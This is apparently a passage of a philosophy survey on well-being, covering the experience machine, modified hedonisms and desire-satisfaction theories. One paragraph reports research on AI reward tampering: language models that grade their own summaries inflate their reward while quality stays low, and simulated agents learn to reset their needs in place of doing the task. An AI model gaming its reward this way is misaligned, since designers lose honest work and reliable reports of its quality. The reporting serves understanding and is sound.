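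Nozick asks readers to imagine exchanging their whole lives for something unfamiliar. If people are reluctant to part with a mug, they would probably hesitate to make this exchange even if the new life were just as real. De Brigard's results therefore weaken the inference from most people's refusal to the conclusion that reality matters to them in itself.

De Brigard's results weaken Nozick's argument less than de Brigard supposes. With only 24 students in each group, the true figure for Monaco could be from about 30 to 70 percent. Hawkins (2016) also points out a flaw in the comparison in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. Nozick's machine offers the best experiences possible, while de Brigard's students were told that the machine had produced the lives they had led so far, with their usual mixture of good and bad. Their choices may show that people do not consider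 life in a machine especially terrible, but a critic of hedonism can accept that and still deny that such a life is the best one.

Basil Smith suggests that the students may have stayed because leaving would mean losing everyone they knew, which is a better reason than mere familiarity. Weijers replies that this helps the hedonists' case. The friends are simulated, so someone who stays for their sake prefers the life he has experienced to a real one.

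In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that risk aversion may affect people's answers, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning and fulfilment there. But people in Second Life talk to one another and can form real friendships, so they have given up much less than someone alone in a tank.

### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's reversal is also biased, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides by changing Nozick's case in stages. He first described the machine more fully, to address some of the irrelevant worries, and the share of students choosing it rose by 16 percentage points. It rose by another 12 points when students had to decide what would be best for a stranger called Boris instead of for themselves. In the final version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without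 knowing it, and had enjoyed himself far more there than in reality. This raised the share by 12 more points, and 55 percent of the 77 students who read this version thought that Boris should choose the machine.

Only the last change deals directly with the status quo. Making the choice for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, but it could change people's answers for another reason, since they may care about the truth in their own lives and think mainly of comfort in a stranger's. So the bias probably accounts for some of the refusals in Nozick's case, but we don't know how many.

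Weijers concludes that the story of Boris gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. He is right that a bare majority for the machine cannot refute hedonism the way philosophers thought a large majority against the machine did. Still, nearly half of the students chose reality, even though Boris's experiences would be vastly more enjoyable in the machine, which on a hedonistic view makes it the better choice for him.

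The others don't have to be hedonists either. As Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, they may think reality is good for Boris but not good enough to make up for so much lost pleasure. This would also help explain why more of de Brigard's students chose reality when it meant living in Monaco than when it meant being in prison.

### Do philosophers know better?

One reply to these experiments is that philosophers are practised at ignoring irrelevant details, so their judgements about the machine deserve more weight than first-year students'. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by giving several versions of the case to philosophers and to other people. The philosophers contradicted themselves from one version to the next almost as often as the others did. Among those who preferred reality, 46 percent of the philosophers misread or embellished the story, compared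 with 39 percent of the others. For example, one participant said that he could not plug in because his girlfriend would be sad.

Published work contains similar lapses. In 2016 the philosopher Ben Bramble objected that artificial intelligence was too primitive to provide the pleasures of love and friendship, though Nozick had stipulated that the machine could. Philosophers also learn as undergraduates that they are supposed to refuse, which may influence the reactions they later report. They may well be better than other people at working out what follows from a judgement about the machine, but that is no reason to trust their judgement itself more.

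### Wanting reality and being better off with it

Even if the biases turn out to be small and most people do care about reality in itself, contact with reality might not be good for them. Hawkins says she would refuse the machine because inside it she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She suspects that this knowledge is good for her, but is fairly sure she would want it even if it weren't. Curiosity and love can lead people to choose things that make their lives worse, and a hedonist can say that they do so in her case.

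A critic might answer that we should count only the refusals that people make for their own good. According to Hawkins, we would need a theory of well-being to identify those, and the machine was supposed to help us choose a theory. Weijers asked survey respondents what would be best for the person, which helps, but they may not have separated that question from whether to enter the machine.

Some hedonists also try to explain why people care about reality. Matthew Silverstein argues that our desires, including the desire for a real life, come from a more basic desire for pleasure. If so, a preference for reality is not evidence that anything besides pleasure is good for us. But this assumes that all human motivation comes from a desire for pleasure, and people who turn down a lifetime of bliss seem to be counterexamples. Silverstein can reply that they have an unconscious desire for pleasure,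 but he would need evidence that it exists.

### Two lives that feel the same

We can avoid some of these difficulties by not asking anyone to choose. Hawkins, developing an idea of Roger Crisp's, compares two lives that are already over. Molly has an excellent life in the real world and dies at 100. Scientists take her twin sister, Polly, away at birth and attach her to a machine, where every moment feels exactly as it does for Molly. Polly also dies contented at 100 and never learns about the machine. Was one of these lives better for the person who lived it?

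A hedonist has to say that the two sisters' lives were equally good. Most people probably think Molly's was better, and status quo bias can't easily explain this, since neither sister gives up a life she knows. The machine has already worked, so readers have no reason to worry that it might break down. Their own curiosity also doesn't affect their judgment in the way it does when they are deciding whether to enter.

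Rowland ran the closest thing to an experimental test. He rewrote the story of Boris so that the two lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three (90 percent) said that Boris should choose the real life. Participants couldn't answer that it made no difference, as a convinced hedonist would want to. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it didn't matter. Most mentioned the importance of reality.

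Weijers and Nicholls make a more serious objection, which they call the "freebie" problem. In Rowland's story Boris can have reality without giving up any pleasure, so someone who is 95 percent sure that only experience matters should still choose reality for him, because there is a 5 percent chance that it will do him some good. The 90 percent who chose it might therefore include many people who are almost convinced that hedonism is true. Weijers and Nicholls argue that to find out whether people value reality, we have to ask them to give up some pleasure for it.

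They think that the same problem arises when people merely judge one life to be better than another, but that seems wrong. If two sealed envelopes very probably contain the same amount of money, but one is rumoured to hold an extra note, it makes sense to take that one and still say, if asked, that the amounts are probably equal. In the same way, someone who is nearly sure of hedonism ought to choose a life like Molly's but say that Polly's was probably just as good. If people say instead that Polly's life was worse, they are not just guarding against the chance that hedonism is false.

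Hedonists can also suggest that we are confusing what is good for Molly with what is good about her. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that the real life in such a pair contributes something to the world and the simulated one does not, so we may prefer the real life on moral grounds. This is plausible if Molly spends her life curing diseases. It is less plausible for another part of Hawkins's example, in which both women want to visit Japan and Molly does, while Polly only seems to. Nobody else is better off because Molly went, yet we are still tempted to think that Polly missed something.

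The judgement that Polly's life was worse than her sister's is the part of Nozick's argument that still stands. The experiments have undermined the claim that nearly everyone would refuse the machine whatever the wording, and with it the claim that only the value of reality could explain why. But anyone who says Polly's life was worse has already rejected hedonism, so the judgement cannot persuade someone who does not share it. Smart would presumably say that her life was as good as her sister's. A hedonist who agrees must explain why that seems false to the rest of us, and most of the explanations that work against Nozick's original case do not work here.

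Accepting the judgement also commits us to less than Nozick's readers often suppose. We can accept it without deciding whether Polly was worse off because she was ignorant of the truth or because she did not get what she wanted, and without concluding that her life was bad. Hawkins's students often say that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum with little hope of anything better, and someone who rejects hedonism can agree.

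## Can happiness be redefined so that false or unreliable happiness counts for less?

Anyone who thinks that Polly's life in the machine was worse than Molly's has to give up the claim that only experience matters, but can still keep happiness at the centre of well-being. One way is to give less value to pleasure taken in something that isn't true. Another is to count people's satisfaction with their lives only if it is informed and their own. A third is to describe well-being as "reliable" happiness.

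We can test these proposals on two people. The first, a standard example in this debate, is a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his firm is sound. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner had embezzled so much that the firm was about to go bankrupt. The second, Nora, has an electrode that gives her steady pleasure. The pleasure isn't about anything, and unlike people in Nozick's machine, she is under no illusion.

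### Pleasure in what is really the case

If pleasure is being pleased about something, as Feldman thinks, every pleasure has an object, which may or may not be real. One version of the theory in Feldman's *Pleasure and the good life* (2004) gives more value to a pleasure whose object is real. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, writes this rule as a formula. If I is the intensity of a pleasure, and S is what the person is pleased about, the pleasure contributes to well-being

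I, if S is really the case

n · I, if it is not

where n is a number between 0 and 1, and well below 1.

Suppose the businessman's pleasure in having a faithful wife has an intensity of 10, and n is 0.1. This pleasure then adds 1 to his well-being instead of 10, so his life went worse than that of a man who felt the same and whose wife was faithful. The rule does not imply that he enjoyed himself any less. Berkovski imagines someone who loves cheesecake, enjoys a slice, and later learns that it was made out of chicken, which he can't stand. His disgust cannot reduce the enjoyment he already had, so the discount has to apply to what the pleasure was worth to him.

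The same example shows why the rule doesn't help with electrodes. If the diner was enjoying the taste, he made no mistake, because he really was having that taste. Only his pleasure in eating *cheesecake* had a false object. Similarly, if Nora is pleased to be feeling the glow, her pleasure keeps its full value because she really is feeling it. If she has no attitude to the glow, it isn't a pleasure in Feldman's sense, but a current whose effect she liked would give her one. The rule even implies that Polly would have done better in her machine if she had enjoyed her sensations instead of being pleased to be in Japan.

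Hedonism doesn't determine the size of the discount. A life of illusions is better than a real one if it contains more than ten times as much pleasure when n is 0.1, or more than twice as much when n is 0.5. Setting n at 0 would avoid this result, but it would also imply that the businessman gained nothing from the years he spent happily believing that his family loved him.

Discounting false pleasures also reduces the value of harmless illusions. A child who is thrilled that Father Christmas has come down the chimney benefits only a fraction as much as she would from an equally thrilling real event. Feldman could exempt some pleasures of the imagination, since a novel reader may be pleased by a fact about the story, such as how it ends. That exemption would not cover the child, because she believes Father Christmas really came. Sumner, discussing evenings spent in virtual reality, thought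 it "excessively puritanical" to hold that reality is always better for us than illusion.

Berkovski mainly objects that the rule brings in a second source of value. G. E. Moore made the same point against Mill's higher pleasures in 1903, arguing that if two experiences are equally pleasant and one is better, something other than pleasure must make it better. Feldman answers by treating the object as part of the pleasure. A tennis fan who shakes Roger Federer's hand then has a different pleasure from one who shakes a lookalike's, even if the two pleasures feel the same. Berkovski compares this to using the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it. We can use the word that way, but that doesn't show we were wrong to think of the desk as a separate thing. A reviewer of *Pleasure and the Good Life* also complains that Feldman abandons the guiding idea of hedonism with his adjustments.

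Someone who only wants the right definition of utility may not care whether it deserves the name "hedonism". But hedonists used to have a simple reason for denying that the affair harmed the businessman: nothing people never experience can affect how well their lives go. If they now accept that it did harm him, they need a new reason for denying that knowledge can benefit people who take no pleasure in it. They also need to explain why a pleasure's value should be adjusted for truth in particular. Feldman describes similar adjustments for whether the thing enjoyed deserves to be enjoyed. Berkovski points out that Aristotle, who was no hedonist, could accept a rule that multiplies each pleasure by the goodness of the activity, with a negative number for torture.

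### Satisfaction that survives the facts

Sumner lets people decide which falsehoods matter. In his 1996 book, he defines well-being as authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008) explains in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* that people are sufficiently informed if no further information would change how they judge their lives, and autonomous if their standards are their own rather than the result of something like indoctrination or exploitation. The autonomy condition is meant to address cases such as a hopeless beggar who says he is satisfied because hardship has taught him to expect very little.

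On Sumner's theory, whether the businessman's life went well depends on how he would judge it if he learned the truth. He might call it a farce, in which case it did not go well, or he might say that he had been cheated but had a great life anyway, in which case it did. Sumner thinks neither answer is the correct one and the choice is up to the businessman.

Berkovski calls the information condition an ad hoc fix to get the intuitive result. That seems too harsh. Sumner starts from the idea that people have authority over how well their own lives are going, and the businessman has not yet used that authority, because he approved of a life with a faithful wife, which is not the life he had.

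But the businessman died without learning the truth, so we have to ask what he would have said. His answer might depend on whether we asked him that evening or ten years later, and Petersen objects that Sumner doesn't tell us which informed judgement should count. Petersen also imagines that the businessman would rather not know, because he doesn't want to risk his pleasant experiences. In that case, it is hard to see how judging his life by what he would say after hearing the news respects his priorities.

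If he would have disowned his life, we still don't know how well off he was. As Berkovski points out, the conditions determine when satisfaction counts, but not what level of well-being to assign when it doesn't. Zero seems too low, and counting part of his satisfaction would again require an unexplained number, as Feldman's view does.

In Petersen's own counterexample, a stranger points a toy gun that you think is real at your head, counts to ten and walks away. If you had known it was a toy, you would have run off. Your terror depended on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it apparently cannot count against your well-being. Sumner could reply that most victims would still call the experience dreadful after learning about the toy. That is probably true, but then whether the terror counts depends on the victim's later opinion, not on whether the belief was false.

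Nora can easily meet both conditions. If she knows all about the electrode, has thought carefully about what she wants from life and approves of the result, no further information will change her mind and nobody has indoctrinated her. She would fail only if the current itself produced her approval, because her standards would then not be her own. Sumner's theory therefore counts against wireheading people without their consent, but it allows that someone who chooses an electrode may have an excellent life. The theory's verdict is less clear if she freely chooses the current and it then changes her standards. Petersen notes that Sumner does not say which account of autonomy is best.

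Sumner exempts small children and animals from both conditions because they cannot meet them, and counts their enjoyment and suffering directly. The child's pleasure in Father Christmas therefore still counts. But if the current left Nora permanently unable to think about her life, she would resemble an animal in this respect, and her pleasure would also count directly unless Sumner limits the exemption to those who never could think about their lives.

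According to *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, anyone who bases well-being on people's attitudes has to separate sound attitudes from flawed ones, which is hard to do while leaving the final say to the person concerned. Sumner mostly leaves that judgment to the person, and Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

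### What "reliable" means in reliable happiness

James Fanciullo's doctoral dissertation, *Reviving Hedonism* (2020), describes well-being, broadly conceived, as a kind of reliable happiness, but it does not give less weight to happiness that is likely to end. On this theory, the risk alone does not make a contented town below a cracked dam worse off than one below a sound dam. Fanciullo combines ordinary hedonism, including Bentham's measures of intensity and duration, with a claim about how people judge what is good or bad for someone. He argues that their intuitions track what has reliably led to enjoyment or unpleasantness in their own experience.

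Only this added claim involves reliability, and it is about the person making the judgement. It does not restrict how happiness may come about or reduce the value of happiness that may not last. Fanciullo explicitly says that being set to have an experience makes nobody better off now.

On this theory, the businessman was exactly as well off as he would have been if all his beliefs had been true. Fanciullo explains why we resist this conclusion. While people are alive, deception is a good sign of future unhappiness, because affairs come to light and firms collapse. When we think a deceived person is badly off, we are in effect predicting that unhappiness, and the prediction is usually sensible. The businessman is dead, so it can no longer come true, but our feeling remains. Fanciullo compares this to relying on a friend who has often let you down. Even if you know for certain that she won't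 this time, you still feel uneasy.

Nora's pleasure also counts in full on Fanciullo's account, which holds that people enjoy an experience when they see themselves as getting something that genuinely attracts them. Nora is attracted to the glow. He thinks a drug addict who enjoys the drug as much as a doctor enjoys her work still seems worse off because drugs tend to lead to misery. If Nora's electrode never fails and does her no harm, it won't lead to misery, and on this account her life is as good as it feels.

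Fanciullo's theory therefore adds no new way to account for danger. Someone who knows about the cracked dam and thinks the people below it are badly off is predicting a harm, and any hedonist can already count that harm by using expected value. Feldman's rule goes a little further. If the townspeople take pleasure in the thought that their dam is sound, that pleasure loses most of its value even if the dam never breaks, though the rule changes nothing for people who never think about the dam.

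### Accepting the machine

Fanciullo belongs with the hedonists who accept that Polly's life was as good as Molly's and try to explain why it seems worse. Bramble argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that the right reason to be a hedonist is the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experience is like. In an example from Berkovski that makes this attractive, Silvio develops a tumour but dies in a car accident before it causes symptoms. The tumour made him less healthy, but it does not seem to have made his life go worse for him. The affair of the businessman's wife did not affect his experience either, so why should it matter more than the tumour? A critic might answer that people want health mainly for what it lets them do and feel, whereas the businessman wanted his wife to be faithful for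 its own sake.

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp gives several reasons why we might be reluctant to accept the experience machine. People usually enjoy achieving things, understanding them and running their own lives, so it is hard to separate the value of these things from the enjoyment. People who aim directly at pleasure also tend to get less of it, so it is useful to care about other things for their own sake. Early human groups probably rewarded successful hunters with food and esteem, which could have taught us to prize accomplishment whether or not it is good for us. Crisp also asks how important our accomplishments would look from a less human point of view, comparing writing *War and Peace* with creating the universe. He doubts that it should matter who brings about an outcome, and suggests that autonomy may be valuable only if we have a kind of free will that may not exist.

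Finally, he imagines a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific advances but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that this life has any value for her.

These arguments vary in strength. Evolution could also explain why people value pleasure, as Crisp admits, though he thinks pleasure's value depends less on other people's opinions. Few of us would envy the joyless novelist, which shows at most that achievements don't benefit people who take no pleasure in them. Feldman can agree, because his rule gives zero pleasure zero value, whether or not its object is real.

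Silverstein explains the reaction away by tracing our desire for reality to the enjoyment it has tended to bring. Fanciullo reports a more general objection from Eden Lin, that this kind of explanation would undermine all our judgements about what is good for us, including the judgement that pleasure is. Lin adds that if our desires grew stronger according to how well they spread our genes, we would not conclude that spreading our genes was the only thing good for us.

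Fanciullo answers that desire is part of enjoyment, so it is no coincidence that our desires lead us towards enjoyment. But they thereby lead us towards what is good for us only if hedonism is true. Fanciullo agrees that the way our desires develop is not in itself evidence for hedonism. He has shown how a hedonist can consistently distrust the judgement about Polly, but he has not given non-hedonists a reason to distrust it.

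One of his own examples is also a problem for his argument. Someone who hates durian, a strong-smelling fruit, will not think that eating it is bad for a friend who loves it. Our intuitions about what is good for people evidently change when we learn more about them. If the feeling that Polly was worse off is only a prediction of unhappiness, it should fade when we learn that the machine never deprived her of any pleasure, but for many people it doesn't.

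Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, suggests that this is because our intuitions don't always respond when someone merely tells us to ignore a practical worry. We have to imagine in detail the circumstances that would make the worry irrelevant, and the machine may then seem less repellent. Weijers's students did become more willing to choose it when he described it more fully, though this does not show that the aversion would ever disappear.

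Crisp applies his hedonism to a case much like Nora's. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live as long as the soul likes. Crisp thinks a hedonist can prefer Haydn's life, because some enjoyments may be so good that no amount of lesser ones could make up for losing them. An angel then offers to change the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's pleasures far more than Haydn's. Crisp believes people enjoy an experience more when they desire it more, so he accepts that the oyster's life would now be better. He suggests this seems wrong to us partly because we judge it by our own desires, which strongly favour a life like Haydn's.

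## Does defining utility as getting what one wants avoid wireheading?

Crisp suspects that our desire for a life like Haydn's distorts our judgement of the oyster's life. A preference theorist can reply that such desires are what make one life better for us than another. Polly wanted a trip to Japan and the businessman wanted a faithful wife. Neither got what they wanted, and on a preference theory, feeling as if they had is not enough. Most people want real friends and achievements, which the experience machine doesn't supply, so the theory seems to avoid the experience machine objection, as Heathwood notes in *Subjective theories of well-being* (2014).

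Whether defining utility as getting what one wants avoids wireheading depends on what people want and on which of their wants the theory counts. Some restrictions that philosophers have added to deal with other problems make the theory vulnerable to wireheading again.

### Wanting the world to be a certain way

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version of the theory. It counts only what people want for its own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player just to hear the Pixies benefits from hearing the band, not from having the player on. Each want has a strength, and a person's well-being is

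W = (total strength of the wants that come true) − (total strength of those that do not)

Getting something adds to a person's utility only if they still want it when they get it. Someone who longs for fame today but loses interest before becoming famous tomorrow gains no utility from it.

Suppose Molly and her sister Polly both want to see Japan (strength 5), have friends (strength 10) and enjoy themselves (strength 20). Molly gets all three and scores 35. Polly gets only the enjoyment, and her two unmet wants are subtracted, so she scores 20 − 15 = 5.

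The sisters' scores differ because two of their wants are about the state of the world. Let *s* be that state and *o* be what a person observes. A world-based goal ranks outcomes by *s*, while a signal-based goal ranks them by *o* or by an inner signal that *o* produces, such as pleasure. The machine makes *o* perfect without improving *s*. Someone with only signal-based goals should therefore enter it, while someone with world-based goals has a reason to stay out. Observations still matter to the second person as evidence. A mother who wants her son to be safe phones him to find out whether he is, and she has no use for a recording of him saying he's fine.

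Designers of AI systems face the same distinction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the reward a system receives from the reward its designers intend. They discussed an older idea, the "delusion box", which lets a system feed itself whatever observations earn the most reward. One of their remedies was to define the goal in terms of the state of the world and use observations only to learn about that state. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained language models to summarise news articles and grade their own summaries. When a model's grade was also its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. Giving itself full marks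 was the best policy for a model with that goal, because honest work could only earn less. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that agents can also settle into tampering when it is not the best policy. Simulated agents earned reward for completing a task and for relieving "needs" that built up over time. When they had an extra action that simply reset the needs, they learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, although completing the task would have earned more than any amount of resetting alone.

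People have goals about their own feelings and goals about the world. Someone with a headache mostly wants the feeling to stop. But Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, writes that he wants to reduce suffering in the world, and that merely feeling as if he had done so would not be enough. Preference theory lets each person decide how much weight to give each kind of goal.

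### Mistaken wants

People often want things that turn out to be bad for them. A thirsty hiker wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the marriage would be unhappy. He also points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet would love it. So it seems that we can get what we want without benefiting, and that we can benefit from things we don't want.

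Information does not always correct the mistake. A man may know that he needs a tooth drilled and still want, above all, to avoid the dentist.

Many preference theorists respond by counting only informed preferences. This deals with the hiker case but helps much less with the next three difficulties.

### Wants that come true without the person's knowledge

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If a person benefits whenever something they want comes true, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Shelly Kagan gives a more extreme example, in which a lover of prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and it happens to be.

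Preference theorists can't simply add that people benefit only from what affects their experience, because the theory avoids the experience machine by denying this. James Griffin, another philosopher of well-being, thinks the theory's breadth is both its attraction and its greatest flaw. If someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you seem worse off even if you never find out. The problem is to keep that result without also implying that you are better off when the number of atoms happens to be what you wanted.

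Parfit suggested counting only wants about one's own life. T. M. Scanlon's proposal was to count only a person's aims, and Parfit takes no steps to cure the stranger. Heathwood objects that both rules leave out too much. A football fan wants her team to win. This isn't about her own life, and it isn't one of her aims, since she knows she can't affect the result, yet she seems to gain something when it wins. He considers requiring instead that people be aware of getting what they want. We can understand this in two ways, which give different results for Polly:

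| Which wants benefit a person by coming true, or seeming to? | The stranger recovers | The fan sees her team win | Polly seems to visit Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any want that comes true | Benefit | Benefit | No benefit |
| Only wants about one's own life | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Only aims | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Wants that the person knows have come true | No benefit | Benefit | No benefit |
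| Wants that the person believes have come true | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit |

Requiring knowledge gives the most intuitive answers to these three cases, but it causes problems elsewhere. If a frustrated want harms people only when they know about it, then the businessman lost a benefit when his wife was unfaithful but suffered no harm, and the unexpected inheritance is no loss at all. Tomasik gives the example of a guest who reads a friend's private diary while the friend is in the shower. He thinks the friend's wish for privacy counts even if she never finds out, and pictures such wishes as invisible strings that we can break without noticing. Scanlon doubts that knowing a want has been satisfied is always enough for a benefit. If someone is curious about a star's chemical composition and hopes it has a certain one, he doesn't think they benefit from being right, even when they learn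 of it.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that people are well off to the extent that they want things for their own sake and believe they have them, whether or not they actually do. He also thinks that being pleased about something is the same as wanting it for its own sake and believing one has it, so he concludes that the best preference theory and the best form of hedonism are the same theory.

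This answers the objection about the stranger, but it turns preference theory into a mental-state theory. On this view, Polly's belief that she is in Japan benefits her as much as Molly's does. Heathwood accepts this, and suggests that deceived people's lives seem worse because they rank low on other scales, such as dignity and achievement. He adds that anyone who disagrees can give more weight to wants that really have come true. That would restore some protection against the machine, but it is the same as Feldman's adjustment for truth and would also leave open how large the adjustment should be.

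### Wants about other people's lives

Many of people's preferences are about others, and counting all of them distorts a utilitarian's sums. Suppose a surgeon can operate on only one of two patients. Ann wants the operation with a strength of 10, and each of her five friends wants her to have it just as strongly. Ben, who has no friends, wants his with a strength of 30. If all these preferences count, operating on Ann does 60 units of good and operating on Ben does 30, so Ann's popularity gives her a better claim to treatment. Tomasik calls this double counting. He suspects that it seems strange mainly because we imagine people who care about everyone, whereas real people care mostly about themselves. That makes the distortion smaller in practice, but it doesn't justify treating Ann instead of Ben.

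A second problem is self-sacrifice. If a woman gives up her holiday to nurse a neighbour because she wants the neighbour to recover, the theory seems to imply that she is serving her own interests. Heathwood's dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), argues that even the simplest preference theory leaves room for sacrifice. Under the formula for W, for example, nursing may satisfy one strong want but frustrate her wants for sleep, company and a week by the sea. If her total is lower than if she had gone away, she has made a sacrifice in the ordinary sense. But if her concern for the neighbour is strong enough, her total is higher, and the theory implies that she gave up nothing on balance, even if she wasn't thinking of herself.

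A theorist could avoid both problems by not counting wants about other people towards a person's well-being. This would weaken the case against the machine, since concern for particular people is one of the main reasons to refuse it. Suppose a father wants above all that his daughter should flourish, and he can help her only by staying outside the machine. If that want does not count towards his well-being, he loses less by plugging in. He may also want to be a good father, which is about his own life and so would still count, but a man who cares about his daughter usually cares more about how things go for her than about his own part in it.

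### Wants for one's own harm

Some people want to be badly off. Heathwood discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he takes a hard, boring and insignificant job to punish himself. He is miserable, but he wanted to be, so defining utility as getting what one wants seems to imply that he is doing well.

Heathwood denies that it does. Being bored means wanting to be doing something else, so some of the man's wants go unmet in each dull hour. If these unmet wants have a total strength of 30 and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 10, he scores 10 − 30 = −20. He is badly off, because getting his wish makes up for only part of his misery.

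The reply fails if his wish to be badly off is stronger than everything else. Suppose the wish has a strength of 40 and everything else adds up to −30. If the wish comes true, he scores 40 − 30 = 10, which makes him well off, so the wish hasn't come true. If it doesn't come true, he scores −40 − 30 = −70, which makes him badly off, so it has. The theory therefore gives no consistent answer about whether he is well off. Ignoring wants about one's own level of well-being would avoid the contradiction, but people commonly have such wants.

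Tomasik imagines a pig whose only wish is to be tortured. The wish grows stronger during the torture, which brings the pig no pleasure. He suggests imagining a mind in which the signal from the emotional part has its sign reversed before it reaches the part that controls behaviour. In that case, he would give most weight to what the emotional part registers, and stop the torture. He acknowledges that this moves his view towards hedonism and takes authority away from the individual, because an outsider could examine someone's brain and overrule what she says she wants.

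Addicts have a milder version of this split, but Tomasik points out that they usually wish they didn't have their cravings, and a preference theorist can let that wish outweigh the craving. Heathwood's later distinction between urges and attraction gives the same result. Preference theorists therefore don't have to say that the woman with the thalamic electrode was doing well just because she kept turning the dial.

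### What would a better-informed person want?

Sobel traces the idea of informed preferences to Mill, who held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would desire if he foresaw and could fully imagine the results of every course open to him. Brandt's test was whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind. Harsanyi counted the preferences that people would have if they knew the facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want.

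All of them can explain why drinking from the river is bad for the hiker and why pineapple is good for someone who has never tried it. They don't help with Parfit's stranger, because knowing more about the disease would not make Parfit stop wanting a cure. They may not help with the guilty man either, since he could know all about his job and still think he deserves it.

David Enoch, a critic of these theories, asks why they should use what people would want with more information if wants are what make things good. We replace a watch's battery because we want to know the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argues that we similarly have reason to improve people's wants only if there is already a fact about what is good for them, which the improved wants would help us find. If there is such a fact, wants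 are not what make things good.

Sobel answers with the example of an ice-cream tasting. The testers clear people's palates between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They want people to respond to the flavour itself and not to a false impression of it, but they don't assume that any flavour is best apart from what people like. On Sobel's account, someone takes the same care when they find out what an option is really like before deciding whether they want it.

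 The analogy supports giving people accurate information, though it gives no reason to make them wiser or more refined as well.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable because no single point of view can take in every life a person might lead. Part of what it is like to live in an Amish community, for example, is not knowing what other lives are like. An adviser who also remembers being a film star therefore can't know that life from the inside. If the adviser lives the two lives in turn, the first affects how the second feels. Erasing the memories in between would prevent this, but then the adviser couldn't compare the two lives. Connie Rosati (1995) added that what we can appreciate depends on our character. Anyone able to appreciate every life would have a very different character from ours, and it is unclear why that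 person's preferences should settle what is good for us.

Different ways of informing people may also produce different wants. A woman who hopes to have a child might lose the wish after watching films of difficult births, and regain it after a week with a friend's baby. She learns something true from both experiences, and her final preference may depend on which comes last or which is more vivid. Tomasik finds this troubling, but would rather choose some plausible procedure for informing people than do without one. A theorist can't choose the procedure by checking which one makes people want worthwhile things, because that would assume an objective list of what is worth wanting. Heathwood suspects that many defenders of informed preferences secretly believe in such a list.

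A person's fully informed preferences may also be alien to him. Someone who enjoys darts and pop songs might, if fully informed, care only for string quartets, but quartets would bore him as he is. Railton's version avoids this, since a sensible adviser would tell him to keep playing darts. But it still relies on the adviser's goodwill. After experiencing far richer lives, the adviser might see the darts player much as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and want only a quick death for him.

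### Are actual wants good enough?

Heathwood calls informed preferences the "deus ex machina" of this literature. He complains that theorists invoke them to meet whatever objection comes up, although a fully informed person could still be weak-willed or have depraved tastes.

Heathwood thinks a theory based on actual wants can handle the hiker's case if we separate what is good in itself from what is good once we include its effects. Suppose the hiker's desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and the illness from drinking the water would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 40. Drinking scores 5 − 40 = −35 and not drinking scores −5, so the theory already implies that he shouldn't drink. It also implies that quenching his thirst is good in itself. Heathwood defends this by imagining that the hiker's life ends a few minutes later whether or not he drinks, before any illness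 begins. The life with the drink then seems slightly better. Similarly, a man who was going to die this afternoon whatever he did would be right to skip the dentist.

Cases where someone enjoys a thing they had not wanted beforehand are no harder to explain. Heathwood describes his wife unexpectedly massaging his shoulders. He had not been wanting a massage, but he wanted it as soon as it began. Someone tasting pineapple for the first time can acquire a want just as quickly. Wants can also disappear, as with what Sidgwick called "Dead Sea apples", things we long for and then find worthless. Someone who buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device after watching late-night advertisements may no longer want it when it arrives, in which case he gains nothing from having it.

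On this view, people need information to predict which of their wants will last and what satisfying them will lead to, but the definition of their good doesn't include information. This seems to handle mistaken wants better than appealing to an imaginary adviser, and it avoids all three objections to informed preferences. It does not solve the problem of the stranger, and Heathwood thinks the simple theory is probably false for that reason.

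### Choosing the electrode

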